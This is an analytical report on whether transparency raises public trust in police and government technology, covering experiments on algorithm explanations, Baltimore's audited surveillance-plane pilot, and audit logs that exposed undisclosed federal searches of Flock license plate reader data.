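Respondents pay more attention to whether things turned out well. In the police vignettes of *Artificial fairness?*, participants thought a decision more trustworthy, competent and unbiased when it succeeded, and when an officer rather than an algorithm had made it. Success is some evidence of a sound method, but a single success depends a lot on luck. Although participants rated the algorithm's decisions lower, those who had read about it then supported police use of algorithms more than those who had read about the officer, by about 0.19 standard deviations. This difference is roughly as large as the smallest drop the plate reader experiment could have detected. Learning about a police technology therefore does not always reduce support for it.

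### Explaining an automated decision

The Prevent experiment suggested that people respond better to reasons than to descriptions of a program. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, distinguished two things a government might offer when an algorithm decides a case. *Accessibility* means that outsiders can examine the algorithm, and *explainability* means that the person concerned gets an understandable explanation of its decision. Respondents read about either a denied visa, where officials have little discretion, or suspected welfare fraud, where they have a lot.

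*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* found that explanations raised trust more than accessibility did, and that some of the gain carried over to the human official involved. The effects did not hold up equally well in both scenarios. *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the study in China. The replication database of FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, records the outcome as mixed: explanations again raised trust, but accessibility also mattered.

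The content of an explanation may hardly matter. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) used a mock version of a Dutch police system that gives people recommendations. In the first experiment, 717 people received a recommendation with no explanation, an account of the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, or both. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. A second experiment with 1,005 people added specific instructions for getting the result they wanted. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to the effort of explaining, whatever the explanation contains.

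Disclosure would then raise trust through goodwill. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in nationally representative samples from France, Germany and Italy. Each respondent judged six systems, in areas from finance to public services, and some of the descriptions included a plain explanation of how the system worked. The explanations made people modestly more willing to let the systems decide, mainly by improving their general attitude toward the systems and much less by changing what they believed about them. People still worried about privacy after reading the explanations.

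If an explanation improves people's attitudes without changing their beliefs, they have learned little from it. Still, the Dutch police explanations were presumably accurate, and people who act on an accurate reason benefit whether or not that reason raised their trust. A useful experiment would test a bad explanation, such as an irrelevant reason for refusing a visa. If it raised trust as much as a good explanation does, agencies could use explanations to dissuade people who ought to appeal.

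### Telling people about the risks

Operators usually choose which facts to disclose, and one experiment indicates how much the choice matters. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 people in the United Kingdom three scenarios each, on tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. Some scenarios described officials doing the work. Others described AI handling routine tasks and listed the benefits. The rest added a paragraph to the benefits about one of three problems:

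- **Dependency:** the state loses the staff who could do the work without AI.
- **Contestability:** people cannot fully challenge what the AI decides.
- **Assessability:** nobody can see clearly how it reaches its decisions.

On a seven-point scale, reading only about the benefits raised respondents' trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also raised their feeling of losing control over government decisions from 4.14 to about 4.50. When the text described the benefits and any one of the three problems, trust fell below its level in the scenarios with human officials, and the feeling of lost control rose to about 5.4. The share of answers on the side of lost control was 45.4% in the scenarios with human officials and 81.6% where the text mentioned dependency.

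Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency from AI raise trust, which then falls as people learn about the drawbacks. They advise governments to explain openly how they are dealing with these drawbacks. But none of their scenarios named a problem together with a remedy, so the experiment can't show whether that advice would work. The Belgian results are not encouraging, since respondents there read about experts' doubts and then about remedies, and reading about the remedies barely helped.

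Based on these results, an operator that cares only about trust should publish the benefits and leave out the rest. Trust produced this way is unwarranted, since the system has the same faults whether or not the text mentions them. The size of the effects also raises a question about the measure. A single page about a hypothetical system moved the average by half a point, although respondents were rating whether the government always acts in its citizens' best interests and makes quick, good decisions. Either people's trust in government is very easy to shift, or their answers partly reflect the tone of what they had just read.

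Studies outside government also find that disclosure can lower trust. According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, which they called the "transparency dilemma". The amount of detail may matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod and Cools gave 40 people news stories with no notice about AI, a one-line notice, or a detailed one, and only the detailed notice lowered trust. With so few participants, they could easily have missed an effect of the one-line notice.

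Consultation may raise trust more than technical detail does. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* summarizes an experiment by Lee-Geiller in which people had more trust in policies made with the help of AI if the government had also consulted citizens, while too much detail about the AI sometimes confused them. The respondents only read that a consultation had taken place, without taking part or seeing whether the government listened. The six-country policing trials found little gain in trust when real meetings led to nothing.

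### Whether openness or trust comes first

*Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?*, a meta-analysis of transparency and trust in government, pooled 436 effects from 49 studies. The average effect was positive and significant but small by any usual standard, at 0.13. It was weaker when the disclosure came through a computer or concerned how officials made decisions, and it varied with how much officials disclosed and whether the content was flattering. This looks like modest support for the claim that openness increases trust.

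But a flaw in much of the research inflates such averages. Many surveys ask the same people how open the government is and how much they trust it, and people who like an institution tend to rate it well on everything. In a review of the field, Ripamonti notes that surveys often find more trust where people see more transparency, while experiments give more ambiguous results.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 residents, 600 trust the police and 400 do not, and nobody has read anything the police have published. Asked whether the police are open about their technology, 70% of those who trust them guess yes, as do 30% of those who don't. Of the 540 people who call the police open, 420 (78%) trust them, compared with 180 (39%) of the 460 who call them closed. A researcher with only these answers might conclude that openness doubles trust, although in this example trust produced the belief in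 openness.

Trust also seems to make people accept the technology. *Live facial recognition* (Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues, 2020) surveyed Londoners about police facial recognition cameras. Just under 60% of the 1,092 people surveyed found the cameras acceptable, according to LSE's *Support for increased police powers depends on public trust* (2020). Worry about privacy had the most influence on whether people accepted them. But people who thought the police trustworthy and legitimate were less troubled by the loss of privacy, and Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford write that opinions of the police predicted acceptance much better than worry about crime did. An earlier community survey on license plate readers also found more support among people who trusted the police.

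If this is right, a force with a good reputation can introduce facial recognition, publish a policy, find that most residents approve, and credit the policy, even though they would have approved anyway. This is reverse causation, because trust in the police, the supposed effect of openness, came first and helped to produce the approval. The London survey measured everything at once, so it can't establish the direction of influence by itself. Still, most Londoners had an opinion of the police long before they had one of facial recognition. Influence can also run the other way, as in the plate reader experiment, where news of the technology changed opinions of the police.

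Polls taken after a system is running have the same weakness. EC1 Echo's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout* reports that 70% of Londoners support police use of facial recognition, though more than half want it only with a clear public benefit and strong safeguards. Face Int, a facial recognition company, commissioned that poll. The campaign group Big Brother Watch instead cites an 8% rise in skepticism within a year in *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026). Neither figure can show the effect of any disclosure, and the 70% cannot be compared with the earlier 60% because the questions differed.

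People who trust an institution do not necessarily trust its technology. *Conditional Values* (2026) cites research in which distrust of people increased trust in AI, as it might for someone who expects officers to be biased and hopes a machine will be neutral. It argues that researchers should measure trust in AI's competence, in companies and in regulators separately. Most studies of attitudes toward AI can't identify causes. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 such studies and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while 12.4% used survey experiments.

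### What participants never find out

Experiments show which way cause and effect run, but their participants never learn whether the operator kept its word. The Belgian respondents read that civil servants would check the computer's results, but the survey ended before any could do so. Most of these experiments used only a text, with no actual operator, so nobody's conduct could have earned or lost the trust they measured. In *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, Busuioc and Maggetti complain that studies of AI offer many ways to raise trust, often without considering whether the AI deserves it.

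The same gap affects advice on how much trust to aim for. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) reports surveys in which people watched a short video about police facial recognition in China and London and then rated their trust in it. It sensibly assumes that trust should match the system, so the highest possible score is the wrong target. But it recommends a moderate-to-high range as a general rule. The right level depends on how often a particular system makes mistakes and what the police do about them, and viewers can't learn either from a video.

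Vignettes also can't capture how disclosure improves conduct, because an official in a story can't become more careful when outsiders start reading the records. Studies of real governments suggest that transparency improves conduct more than it raises trust. *25 Years of Transparency Research* (Cucciniello et al., 2017) reviewed 187 publications from 1990 to 2015 and concluded that transparency helps increase participation, improve financial management and reduce corruption, but is less effective at producing trust. Open Government Partnership's *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?* (2018), which pools 56 studies, finds a small but significant reduction in corruption, with larger effects for budget openness and online disclosure.

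Real disclosures also keep producing news. After a police force publishes its plate reader searches, reporters and residents can compare them with the rules, as some have done with records from Flock Safety's network, and what they find may change opinions far more than the original announcement. Researchers could test some of this in a survey at little cost. They could show people an operator's promise and, a month later, an audit that found the promise kept or broken, while another group saw only the audit. If a broken promise reduced trust in the operator more than the same misconduct without one, publishing the promise would at least have given the operator more to lose by breaking the rules.

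## Baltimore's surveillance plane: secret in 2016, public in 2020

Baltimore came close to testing across a whole city whether transparency about surveillance raises trust in the police. In 2016, its police used a private company's surveillance planes without telling residents. In 2020, they used the same company again, but this time they published rules for the plane, flew it for six months and let outside auditors check whether they had followed the rules, which they mostly had.

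### The 2016 flights

Persistent Surveillance Systems, an Ohio company founded by former Air Force officer Ross McNutt, photographed Baltimore from the air for about 300 hours in the first eight months of 2016. The police had not sought public approval, and residents learned of the flights in August from a Bloomberg article. Police Commissioner Kevin Davis likened the system to the city's existing street cameras. Mayor Stephanie Rawlings-Blake said she had only recently learned of it, though she supported it. Public backlash led the police to stop the flights. The fullest account is in *Brief of the Policing Project as Amicus Curiae* (Friedman, Heydari and Isaacs, 2020), a court filing with the Policing Project's audit of the later program attached.

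The National Policing Institute (2017) thought the program might help solve crimes and cut the cost of investigations, but wanted a more rigorous evaluation. According to Baltimore Fishbowl's *BPD's aerial surveillance program holds potential, needs study*, the institute's review also concluded that the program had not been secret. This conclusion is hard to accept because even the mayor had only just heard of the program.

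### How analysts traced people

Each plane carried twelve cameras, which together covered about 32 square miles and took one picture a second. A pixel covered roughly 1.45 square feet of ground, so a person appeared as one or a few dim dots and a car as 15 to 20 pixels. Analysts could not recognize a face or read a license plate in the images.

To trace someone, an analyst started from a place and time, such as a shooting, and clicked on a dot. The software moved one picture forward or back, and the analyst clicked on the dot again. Analysts needed at least two hours to work through an hour of pictures, and clouds or traffic could make them lose track of the dot.

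The trail showed when the dot had passed a street camera or a license plate reader, so analysts and detectives could go straight to the right moment in those records to find a face or a plate number. In one investigation, the trail led past a shop's private camera. Detectives ran the suspect's face through facial recognition software and arrested him.

The police and the company described the system as "one pixel per person". That was roughly accurate for the aerial pictures, but it gave residents a poor idea of a system meant to identify people.

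### The announced pilot

Michael Harrison, who became police commissioner in March 2019, at first declined to back the planes, saying he could not endorse "something that's not evidence-based", according to Baltimore Fishbowl's *Harrison declines to join Greater Baltimore Committee in endorsing spy plane*. That December he announced a six-month pilot to gather evidence. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, paid $3.7 million for the pilot and jointly required independent evaluation with the police. RAND, a research organization, studied crime, and the University of Baltimore surveyed residents. The Policing Project audited the program's effects on civil liberties, which the Pulitzer Center says cost $80,000.

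The published agreement limited the planes to daylight and to four kinds of crime: murders and attempted murders, shootings with injuries, armed robberies and carjackings. Analysts would trace people to and from crime scenes, and the company would delete its pictures after 45 days unless an investigation needed them.

The public had little chance to change these terms. The police held public presentations in March 2020 but canceled the later ones. In *NAACP LDF Comment Letter on Baltimore Aerial Surveillance Pilot Program* (2020), the NAACP Legal Defense Fund asked the city to wait until residents could give meaningful input. The city's Board of Estimates, which approves contracts, voted for the agreement on April 1, shortly after it became public. The elected City Council did not vote on it and could not have written rules for the planes, because the state of Maryland has controlled Baltimore's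 police since 1860.

### What the polls measured

Supporters of the planes often cited a poll from October 2019. The Rev. Alvin Hathaway commissioned it from Hart Research Associates with a $40,000 grant from the Abell Foundation, according to Governing. Hart polled 500 registered voters, and 74% were in favor, 20% were opposed and 6% were unsure, according to The Washington Times (2019). Hart asked about "a program to conduct aerial surveillance over the city of Baltimore" and said its purpose was "to reduce serious crimes like murder".

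The Appeal objected in *Uncritical Reporting on a Biased Baltimore Spy Plane Poll* that the poll's wording was loaded and left out the harms. It also pointed out that the Abell Foundation had promoted the planes, and that Hathaway and the foundation's president sat on the board of a business group that supported them. The wording is the more serious problem, because the question presented reducing murders as the program's purpose and mentioned no drawbacks. Descriptions like this raised trust in the experiments on government AI. The poll probably shows how many voters would accept planes that reduced murder, but nobody knew whether these planes would.

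The university's researchers ran two surveys and deliberately sampled more heavily in poor areas with high crime. In the first, from June 2 to July 17, 2020, 55% of the 844 participants supported the program, according to the University of Baltimore's *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support for City's Aerial Investigation*. The second, in spring 2021, reached only 356 people. *Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Project* (Cotten, Wasileski and colleagues, 2021) reports that 55.9% of them supported the planes and 28.1% did not.

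The response rates were 5.2% and 2%, and Cotten and colleagues warn that their results do not represent the city. Even if both samples had been random, they would have been too small to reliably detect a drop in support of about six points.

Many people apparently wanted the planes while doubting the police who used them. The average score for police legitimacy was 2.73 out of 5 in the first survey and 2.82 in the second, both below the midpoint. Ratings of fair treatment rose slightly, but so did the belief that officers were biased. Among respondents who gave their race, 69% of Black people and 51% of white people supported the planes.

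In the second survey, Cotten and colleagues also tested people's knowledge by asking whether six statements about the program were true, and counted "true" as the right answer to all six. One statement was that the program could not track people or vehicles in real time, and the 40% who called it false were marked wrong. But the agreement allowed real-time support in emergencies if the commissioner approved it in writing, and the pictures reached the ground within seconds. The auditors found no real-time tracking during the pilot, so the statement was accurate about what the police had done but not about what the system could do.

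### Did the planes help solve crimes?

In its interim results, RAND (2021) found that the planes provided evidence on only 10% of the crimes they were meant to help solve, partly because they flew only by day. Among cases not solved within a day, police cleared those with aerial evidence 7 percentage points more often than similar cases without it, a statistically significant difference.

If the aerial evidence caused that whole difference, and had the same effect in every case where it was available, it would have raised the clearance rate for all the target crimes by about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly six more solved cases out of 874. But the evidence may not fully explain the difference, because the planes captured only outdoor daytime crimes, which may be easier to solve anyway. RAND had not yet estimated the citywide effect.

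The police department's own early figures were similar. CBS News reported in *Baltimore Police Department Releases Preliminary Report On Aerial Surveillance Program* that police had closed 24% of cases with aerial evidence and 18% of the others. But at one public meeting, company representatives had claimed that the planes raised closure rates by "two to three times". They also said that the Supreme Court had upheld the program, although the Court had never ruled on anything like it.

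### What the auditors found

The Policing Project's auditors found that the police had respected several of the published limits. The planes did not fly at night, the company worked only on the four kinds of crime, and its analysts did not start investigations themselves. The police also decided not to use the planes to find people with open arrest warrants for those crimes, because the agreement did not provide for it. But the auditors also found large gaps between the program and its public description.

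| What residents or the courts heard | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Analysts trace people to and from crime scenes | Detectives also had them watch homes and follow vehicles that had not been at a crime scene |
| Tracking can last twelve hours at most | One report followed a vehicle on three different days and listed eleven places where it stopped |
| The company deletes most pictures after 45 days | It was keeping most of them indefinitely |
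| The planes will also help investigate police misconduct and help defense lawyers | Neither use played a meaningful role in the pilot |
| Planes will fly four routes across the city | In the first five months, 99% of flights used two routes, centered on mostly Black East and West Baltimore |

Analysts tracked people at places other than crime scenes under what the police called "Supplemental Requests", a term that does not appear in the agreement. Police lawyers approved these requests after the flights had begun. In one case, analysts watched the home of a suspect's mother over two days and followed the people who came and went. The requests still concerned the four crimes, but Friedman and colleagues explain that outsiders cannot easily check why a detective wanted to watch a particular house, whereas anyone can check afterward that a shooting took place where a trail begins.

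The company kept so many pictures because, if its planes had captured anything relevant to a request, it stored every picture from that day, covering every neighborhood in view. Its software could not reliably save part of a picture, and the company thought prosecutors or defense lawyers might want the rest. Police could then use the stored pictures in other cases.

### The court ruling and the end of the program

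Community groups had sued to stop the flights. On November 5, 2020, a federal appeals panel ruled two to one for the police, relying partly on the twelve-hour limit and the 45-day deletion rule. Before the hearing, the auditors, Friedman and colleagues, had told the city's lawyers that the lawyers' account was inaccurate. The lawyers had filed a correction, but it still left out tracking unconnected to a crime scene. The auditors did not accuse the lawyers of bad faith. On November 27 they published the audit and sent it to the court themselves.

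On June 24, 2021, the full U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed the decision by eight votes to seven in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*. It held that because the program let police work out the whole pattern of a person's movements, looking at the data was a search, and doing so without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. One dissenter called the ruling the most stunning judicial overreach he had seen in 31 years on the court, according to the Maryland State Bar Association's *Maybe City's Soaring Crime Rates Don't Justify Constant Aerial Surveillance After All*.

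By then the pilot had ended, on schedule, on October 31, 2020, and the city had not renewed it. The Policing Project says in *Featured Resources* that its audit was a factor in that decision and that the appeals court cited it. The audit can't have been the only factor, since Brandon Scott, who had voted against the contract as council president, became mayor in December. According to Justia's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the city deleted most of the pictures and then asked the court to dismiss the case as moot. The court refused because the police still held the data that had proved useful. Outside scrutiny or the wish to end the lawsuit may have prompted the deletion.

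### Was the support warranted?

Supporters were right to believe some of what they were promised. They mostly wanted help with violent crime, and the police did use the planes only for violent crime. Someone who cared only about catching killers might not have minded learning about the Supplemental Requests.

But the limits mattered to many people. In the second survey, two-thirds of respondents supported using the planes to investigate murders, but fewer than four in ten supported using them for protests or unrest. Support that depends on limits is warranted only if people would withdraw it when the operator breaks them. The first survey took place while the company was keeping pictures past the deadline, and on July 20, 2020, the police told the company to stop deleting pictures until the end of August. Respondents could not react because nobody had told them. Their support was unwarranted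 to the extent that it depended on the published limits.

Supporters also had weak grounds for believing in the benefits. In the second survey, 64% of them said the planes would help solve crime, and only 16% said the pilot had been successful. The audit and RAND's first results were public by then, but fewer than half of all respondents said they had kept up with news about the planes.

Inaccurate disclosure can leave people less able to judge an operator than silence does. Residents who read in 2020 that police kept the pictures for 45 days had a false belief and a reason to stop asking, whereas residents who had heard nothing in 2016 had no particular belief about how long police kept them. An operator therefore has to update its published policy when its practice changes. The auditors recommended that police give notice and get formal approval before they expand what such a system does.

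Publishing the rules still helped, because auditors could then check whether the police followed them. In 2016 the police had no public limit on tracking. The audit was also a test that the program could fail, but residents couldn't use the results during the program because they came four weeks after the last flight.

### What the two programs cannot show

The evidence can't establish that secrecy caused the backlash in 2016 or that openness won support in 2020. No comparable survey measured residents' opinion of the planes, or their trust in the police, before and after the 2016 exposure. The anger that ended the program may have come from a minority. The 74% in the later poll and the 55% in the first survey came from different samples, which were asked different questions.

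The city had also changed by 2020. Bloomberg's article appeared about two weeks after the Justice Department condemned discriminatory policing in Baltimore, and little more than a year after Freddie Gray died in police custody. By 2020 the police had a new commissioner and were under a court-enforced reform agreement, and years of high homicide rates may have made residents more willing to try the planes. The first survey began during the national protests over George Floyd's murder, which could have reduced support. The 2020 program was also narrower. In 2016 analysts had also worked on illegal dumping and hit-and-runs, so some people may have preferred the 2020 version for its limits rather than its openness.

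## Flock Safety: what published search records revealed

Baltimore residents learned how far analysts had exceeded the plane's published limits only because outside auditors could read the program's records. Such checks are easier with license plate readers, because the software logs every search and outsiders can often get the logs through public records laws. Since 2025, residents, reporters and researchers have used the logs to check what police departments and Flock Safety, the leading American supplier of the readers, had told the public about who could search the data.

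### How one search reaches thousands of cities

Flock, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies by February 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). Its cameras photograph every passing car. Software then turns each picture into searchable text that records the plate number, make, color, and details such as a roof rack or bumper sticker. Officers can look up where a car has been, search for cars that fit a description, or get an alert when a car on a hotlist passes a camera.

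Much of the value to police, and much of the risk to drivers, comes from data sharing between agencies. According to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), each agency's cameras form a network, which the agency can keep to itself or open to particular agencies, to all those within a certain distance, to its state, or to the whole country. An officer's search runs across every network open to that officer. The officer has to enter a reason, and the software records the search in the logs of the officer's own agency and of each agency whose cameras it covered. A search for one car can therefore appear in the logs of thousands of police departments.

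| Record | What it contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency portal | Totals and settings that the agency chooses to publish, sometimes with a limited log | Anyone |
| Network Sharing report | The agencies with which this agency has agreed to share data | The agency |
| Organization Audit | Searches by the agency's own officers | The agency |
| Network Audit | Searches of the agency's cameras by outsiders | The agency |

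Outsiders usually need a records request to see anything beyond the portal. In 2025 the two audits listed the officer, the plate, the time, the stated reason and the number of networks searched. They left out the result, so a reader can't tell whether the officer found the car.

### What Grand Rapids residents can look up

Grand Rapids, Michigan, has 31 city-owned Flock cameras. The city has had a surveillance policy with annual reports since 2015, but it exempted plate readers because police were already using them. At a public meeting on August 25, 2026, a city commissioner asked which agencies could search the city's data, and the police officers present didn't answer directly (Dailey, 2026, *Grand Rapids police, Flock officials face questions over data sharing and ICE*). Officials had already acknowledged that some of the agencies were federal.

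The city manager then ended the exemption. Under the City of Grand Rapids' *AO 2026-01 Automated License Plate Readers* (2026), the surveillance policy's rules on reporting, audits and complaints have applied to the Flock system since September 7. Any renewal or expansion will need a committee review and a City Commission vote, according to the City of Grand Rapids' *City brings automated license plate reader technology under surveillance policy*. The police opened a transparency portal the same week.

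The portal shows residents how often officers search Flock data and the reasons they give (*New Flock Transparency Portal Reveals How Often Mich. Police Search Plate Data*, 2026). That is more than residents could see in August, and it would reveal a sudden jump in use. But Andrew Feikema, a citizen member of the committee, pointed out at the August meeting that an officer could give a false reason. Flock's representative replied that lying about a search is misuse and may be illegal, which is true but doesn't help anyone detect the lie.

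Milwaukee's police portal, opened the same month, has the same weakness. It showed 1,008 searches in 30 days, according to WTMJ's *Milwaukee law enforcement launch Flock transparency portals amid community pushback* (2026). The page would have looked the same if ten of those searches had been officers looking up former partners under the label "wanted for arrest".

Counts of a department's own searches also leave out most searches of its camera data. East Lansing Info's *Thousands of Weekly Searches Tap Into ELPD's Flock Data* reports that outside agencies ran tens of thousands of searches in another Michigan city in 30 days in July and August 2026. Few of the logged searches came from local police. *Grand Rapids has spent $182,000 on Flock license plate cameras since 2025* (McClallen, 2026) reports that 1,600 agencies in 42 states can search Grand Rapids' data.

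The most worrying known search in Grand Rapids came to light before the portal existed. In early 2025, a user listed as "J. Mar" ran a search through the city's Flock account and gave the reason "deportation warrant". A local television station later obtained records suggesting that the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives was responsible. A page that covers only the past 30 days, as Milwaukee's does, would have dropped the search long before anyone asked about it.

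Many residents responded to the portal by thanking the commissioners for being more open, but one asked them to freeze outside sharing and let the contract expire in June 2027 (WGVU, *Kent County and Grand Rapids PD launch transparency portals*, 2026). Two months later, a commissioner called for ending the contract but lacked the support to do so immediately (Dunmire, *Grand Rapids leaders debate future of Flock cameras*, 2026).

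### What the logs showed in 2025

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police around the country had been searching Flock data on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It could tell because officers had typed "ICE" or "illegal immigration" as their reason for searching. The same month, it reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The search covered cameras in Washington State, where abortion is legal, and the reason recorded in the log in the town of Prosser was "had an abortion, search for female".

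Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, answered in June that sharing was "a local decision" and urged agencies to use their audits. In July, Berkeley's police audited searches of the city's data and found that outside agencies had used the terms "ICE" and "CBP" (US Customs and Border Protection), according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), a city oversight body. In August, a Denver television station found that CBP could search data from police departments that had not meant to share with federal authorities. The board also cites an Illinois state audit from that month, which found that Flock had broken state law by giving CBP access.

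Langley had denied that Flock had federal contracts. The company then admitted to pilot programs with two federal agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, and Langley conceded that some of its public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". Flock has since ended both pilots and says it has removed federal agencies from its statewide and nationwide searches.

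The University of Washington researchers asked 48 agencies in their state for audits and sharing reports, and published their findings on October 21, 2025. At least eight agencies had opened their networks directly to the US Border Patrol at some point that year. Logs from at least ten more showed Border Patrol searches between May and August, though those agencies had not explicitly authorized access. A user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office had entered "ICE" as the reason for two searches across 89 networks, although state law restricts police from helping with civil immigration enforcement.

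Agencies' lists of sharing partners were a poor guide to actual searches. Olympia and Renton each listed no partners outside Washington State, but Renton's log contained Border Patrol searches and Olympia's did not. A resident comparing the two lists would have found no reason to trust one city more than the other. Renton's report also listed 91 networks that its own officers could search, while its audit recorded searches across as many as 6,511.

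Even police officials in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood learned of the Border Patrol searches from the researchers, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*, and at least three departments changed their programs that week. The Border Patrol was listed on Auburn's and Lakewood's own sharing reports, so either department could have found out by reading them.

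Flock Safety replied the next day in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), complaining of "many mischaracterizations and factual errors" and saying that the researchers had never contacted the company. But the counts came from Flock's own audits. The logs establish that the searches happened, but the researchers could not tell whether the Border Patrol had gained access through the pilot program or because departments had ticked a box that shares data nationwide.

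Five cities refused to release their Network Audits, arguing that reports they had never reviewed were not public records. Sedro-Woolley said it had no records because it had never run either audit.

### Mountain View audits its own cameras

Police in Mountain View, California, had worked with Flock on a system meant to bar data sharing outside the state and give access only to agencies that the police chief or a deputy had approved. The city's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (January 30, 2026) reported that both limits had failed.

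From August to November 2024, Flock left a nationwide search setting on for Mountain View's first camera without the police department's permission or knowledge. Several federal agencies used it, including two offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. ICE was not among them, according to ABC7's *Mountain View suspends license plate readers*. A statewide search setting was also on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras until the police found it on January 5, 2026. According to the Berkeley board, more than 250 California agencies made about 600,000 unauthorized searches as a result.

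The police apologized and published the findings themselves, along with a defense of the cameras. They attribute the findings to an audit that the department started on its own, though the Mountain View Voice, a local newspaper, had requested the records while the audit was under way (*Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data*, 2026). Flock had kept no records from those months in 2024, so nobody can determine whether the federal searches returned any drivers' data. Langley had promised in June 2025 that every search would stay permanently in the audit trail of every agency involved.

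On February 2 the police chief turned off all 30 cameras and said he had lost confidence in the vendor. The City Council voted unanimously on February 24 to end the contract.

### A resident's request in Pflugerville

Pflugerville, a Texas city of about 68,000 people near Austin, discovered a similar failure only because a resident obtained six months of its logs under the Texas Public Information Act. The city was negotiating a two-year extension with stricter data rules at the time. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas*, the logs contained nearly 1.6 million searches by 459 outside organizations, some of them outside Texas. Flock's website listed 78 organizations with access, all in Texas.

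Jonathan Coffman, a council member, said that city staff had checked the settings and found them correctly configured to block statewide and national sharing, but he wrote that the system "appears to be doing something else." Tech Brew's *How 1 town's Flock data reached 459 agencies* reports that Flock told the police a bug had let the city's records come up in national searches. Flock's monthly reports to the police had shown only searches by the department's own officers and authorized agencies, so police who relied only on them would have known less than the resident did.

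On August 25, 2026, the council voted unanimously to end the agreement, and the city covered its 28 cameras. Mayor Doug Weiss said, "we can't engage with organizations we can't trust". More than 150 people had written to ask for the cancellation.

Most of the 1.6 million outside searches were probably routine, and few are likely to have returned a picture of a Pflugerville car. Outsiders searched about 315 times as often as Pflugerville's own police, who ran 5,078 searches in the same six months. But an officer who looks for a stolen truck across thousands of networks adds a line to Pflugerville's log even if the truck has never been near the city. The 459 outside organizations averaged about 19 searches a day each, which is unremarkable for police work. The out-of-state agencies named in press reports accounted for only 865 of the searches. The difference between 459 and 78 is more damaging,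 because it concerns the city's promise about who would have access.

### Checking the claim that Flock cut back the logs

Raw records let outsiders ask questions that the operator didn't anticipate. Even a portal that reported every category accurately would not have prompted anyone to compare two lists of agencies, because the operator chooses which list to publish. This advantage depends on what the records contain, and campaigners say Flock has made them much less useful.

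*Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (Van Pelt, 2025) quotes a December 9, 2025 email in which a Flock vice president told customers that Network Audits would no longer include the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle's description or the free-text reason. The article, published on Have I Been Flocked, a campaign site that collects the logs, also quotes a reply to a records request in which a police department said Flock made the change on December 11. The site reports that logs from Kyle, Texas, for early 2026 had every case number and every plate in the network files masked or blank. This is consistent with Flock's change, although the city could have done the masking itself.

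All of this evidence reached the public through opponents of the company, but news organizations confirm parts of the wider complaint. Michigan Public reports that Flock added a menu from which officers must choose an offense type. Hill Country News' *Texas city charges $2 million for Flock records* (2026) reports that one Texas suburb wanted $2.3 million to answer questions about how its police use the cameras, though that obstacle was a city's fee rather than a change in Flock's software. The quoted email is detailed enough that the December change very probably happened as van Pelt describes it.

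Flock said it removed the details to protect officers and active investigations, and that concern has some merit. A published log with full plate numbers could warn a suspect, and it would expose every innocent driver whom police had looked up. But an agency can mask plates in the copy it releases. Flock removed the details from the copy that goes to the department whose cameras outsiders have searched, so that department can no longer see which officer elsewhere was looking for whom. Reporters had also used the free-text reasons to find the immigration and abortion searches.

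The remaining records are still useful. The Pflugerville resident needed only the names of the agencies. In Florida, authorities arrested a deputy in September 2026 after reporters noticed odd patterns in a department's audit data. He had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that litigates against license plate readers and keeps a database of misuse cases.

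### Flock's reforms and the police case

In response to the 2025 findings, Flock said in October 2025 it had begun filtering out search terms related to civil immigration enforcement or reproductive health care where state law forbids such searches. It later added the offense menu. Susie O'Hara, a council member in Santa Cruz, California, objected that an officer helping with an immigration case could choose a more "palatable" option. The filters therefore stop honest users who don't know the law, but they make users who are willing to lie harder to find, because the log no longer contains the word that would have revealed the search's purpose.

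A larger package of changes followed on August 13, 2026. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that every police customer will have to use an audit tool by January 1, 2027. The tool flags abnormal searches and locks the user out until the agency reviews them. Officers will need a code tying each search to a case, and emergency overrides will trigger a review. Flock is also cutting the standard storage period from 30 days to seven and letting agencies decide which types of offense outsiders may search for.

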